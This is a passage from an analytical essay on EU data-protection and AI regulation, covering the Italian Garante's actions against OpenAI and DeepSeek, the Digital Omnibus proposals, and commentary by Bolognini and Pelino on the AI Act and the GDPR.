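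The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a suitable legal ground before it began processing the data. It did not rule that legitimate interest can never justify training. It also objected to the lack of age checks and to poor information for users, and it treated false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers as a breach of the accuracy principle. Bolognini had listed accuracy as a difficulty in 2019, but he was concerned with the speed of processing rather than invented facts.

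Bolognini's only known comment on the case is the favourable joint one in the 2025 guide, from before the Rome court annulled the fine.

The Garante's action in January 2025 against the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek tested Bolognini's old doubt about enforcing the GDPR abroad. The companies replied that the GDPR did not apply to them and that their app was no longer in Italian app stores. According to Chambers, the Garante found that people in Italy could still use the service through its website, and ordered the companies to stop processing those people's data. The order shows that the Garante was willing to claim jurisdiction over the companies, but enforcing it against a company in China is much harder.

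The Commission's proposal would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI where appropriate. They would still have to weigh people's interests and offer an unconditional right to object. The national authorities had already accepted in December 2024 that this legal ground can support training in some cases, so the proposal would mainly add certainty. It would not have fixed OpenAI's failure to choose a ground in advance.

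The right to object is also difficult to exercise in practice. A company can remove a person's data from a training set, but a model already trained on that data usually contains no separate record to delete.

In May 2026 the Garante's president, Stanzione, described the reform to the Italian parliament as part of an effort to reduce administrative burdens, especially for smaller companies, while preserving adequate protection of fundamental rights (*Memoria del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2026). *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), an alert from the law firm Legance, put the GDPR part at a "considerably more contested stage" that month than the AI part, on which negotiators had just reached a deal. How far the negotiations had got by December is unclear.

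Bolognini has no known public position on either proposal. The closest document is a position paper, *Proposals for improving the Digital Omnibus*, which draws partly on a public discussion his Institute held in Rome on 10 September 2025. The paper calls for a more proportionate GDPR that fits better with other EU laws and leaves more room for innovation. This resembles his 2019 warning against rigid readings of the GDPR, but it is not clear whether he contributed to the paper.

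### Complexity and rights

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), finds that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted but that the combination is very complex. The loan example supports both findings. Each duty in it seems to serve a purpose, but the bank has to deal with two sets of roles, two impact assessments and two authorities. A large bank can hire a firm like Bolognini's to sort this out, but the same analysis costs a small lender far more per loan.

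Enrico Pelino, who directed the commentary on privacy law with Bolognini, is more concerned about the people the AI Act is meant to protect. In *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, Pelino (2024) doubts that the Act is as human-centred as EU institutions say it is, and considers it a retreat in some respects.

The AI Act takes no GDPR right away from a rejected loan applicant and adds a right to an explanation under Article 86. On the texts alone, Pelino's criticism is therefore too strong for this case. The postponement, which came after he wrote, gives his criticism more weight. If the software company puts its scoring system on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the high-risk duties will not apply to the system. Applicants would then have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which the Commission is proposing to loosen.
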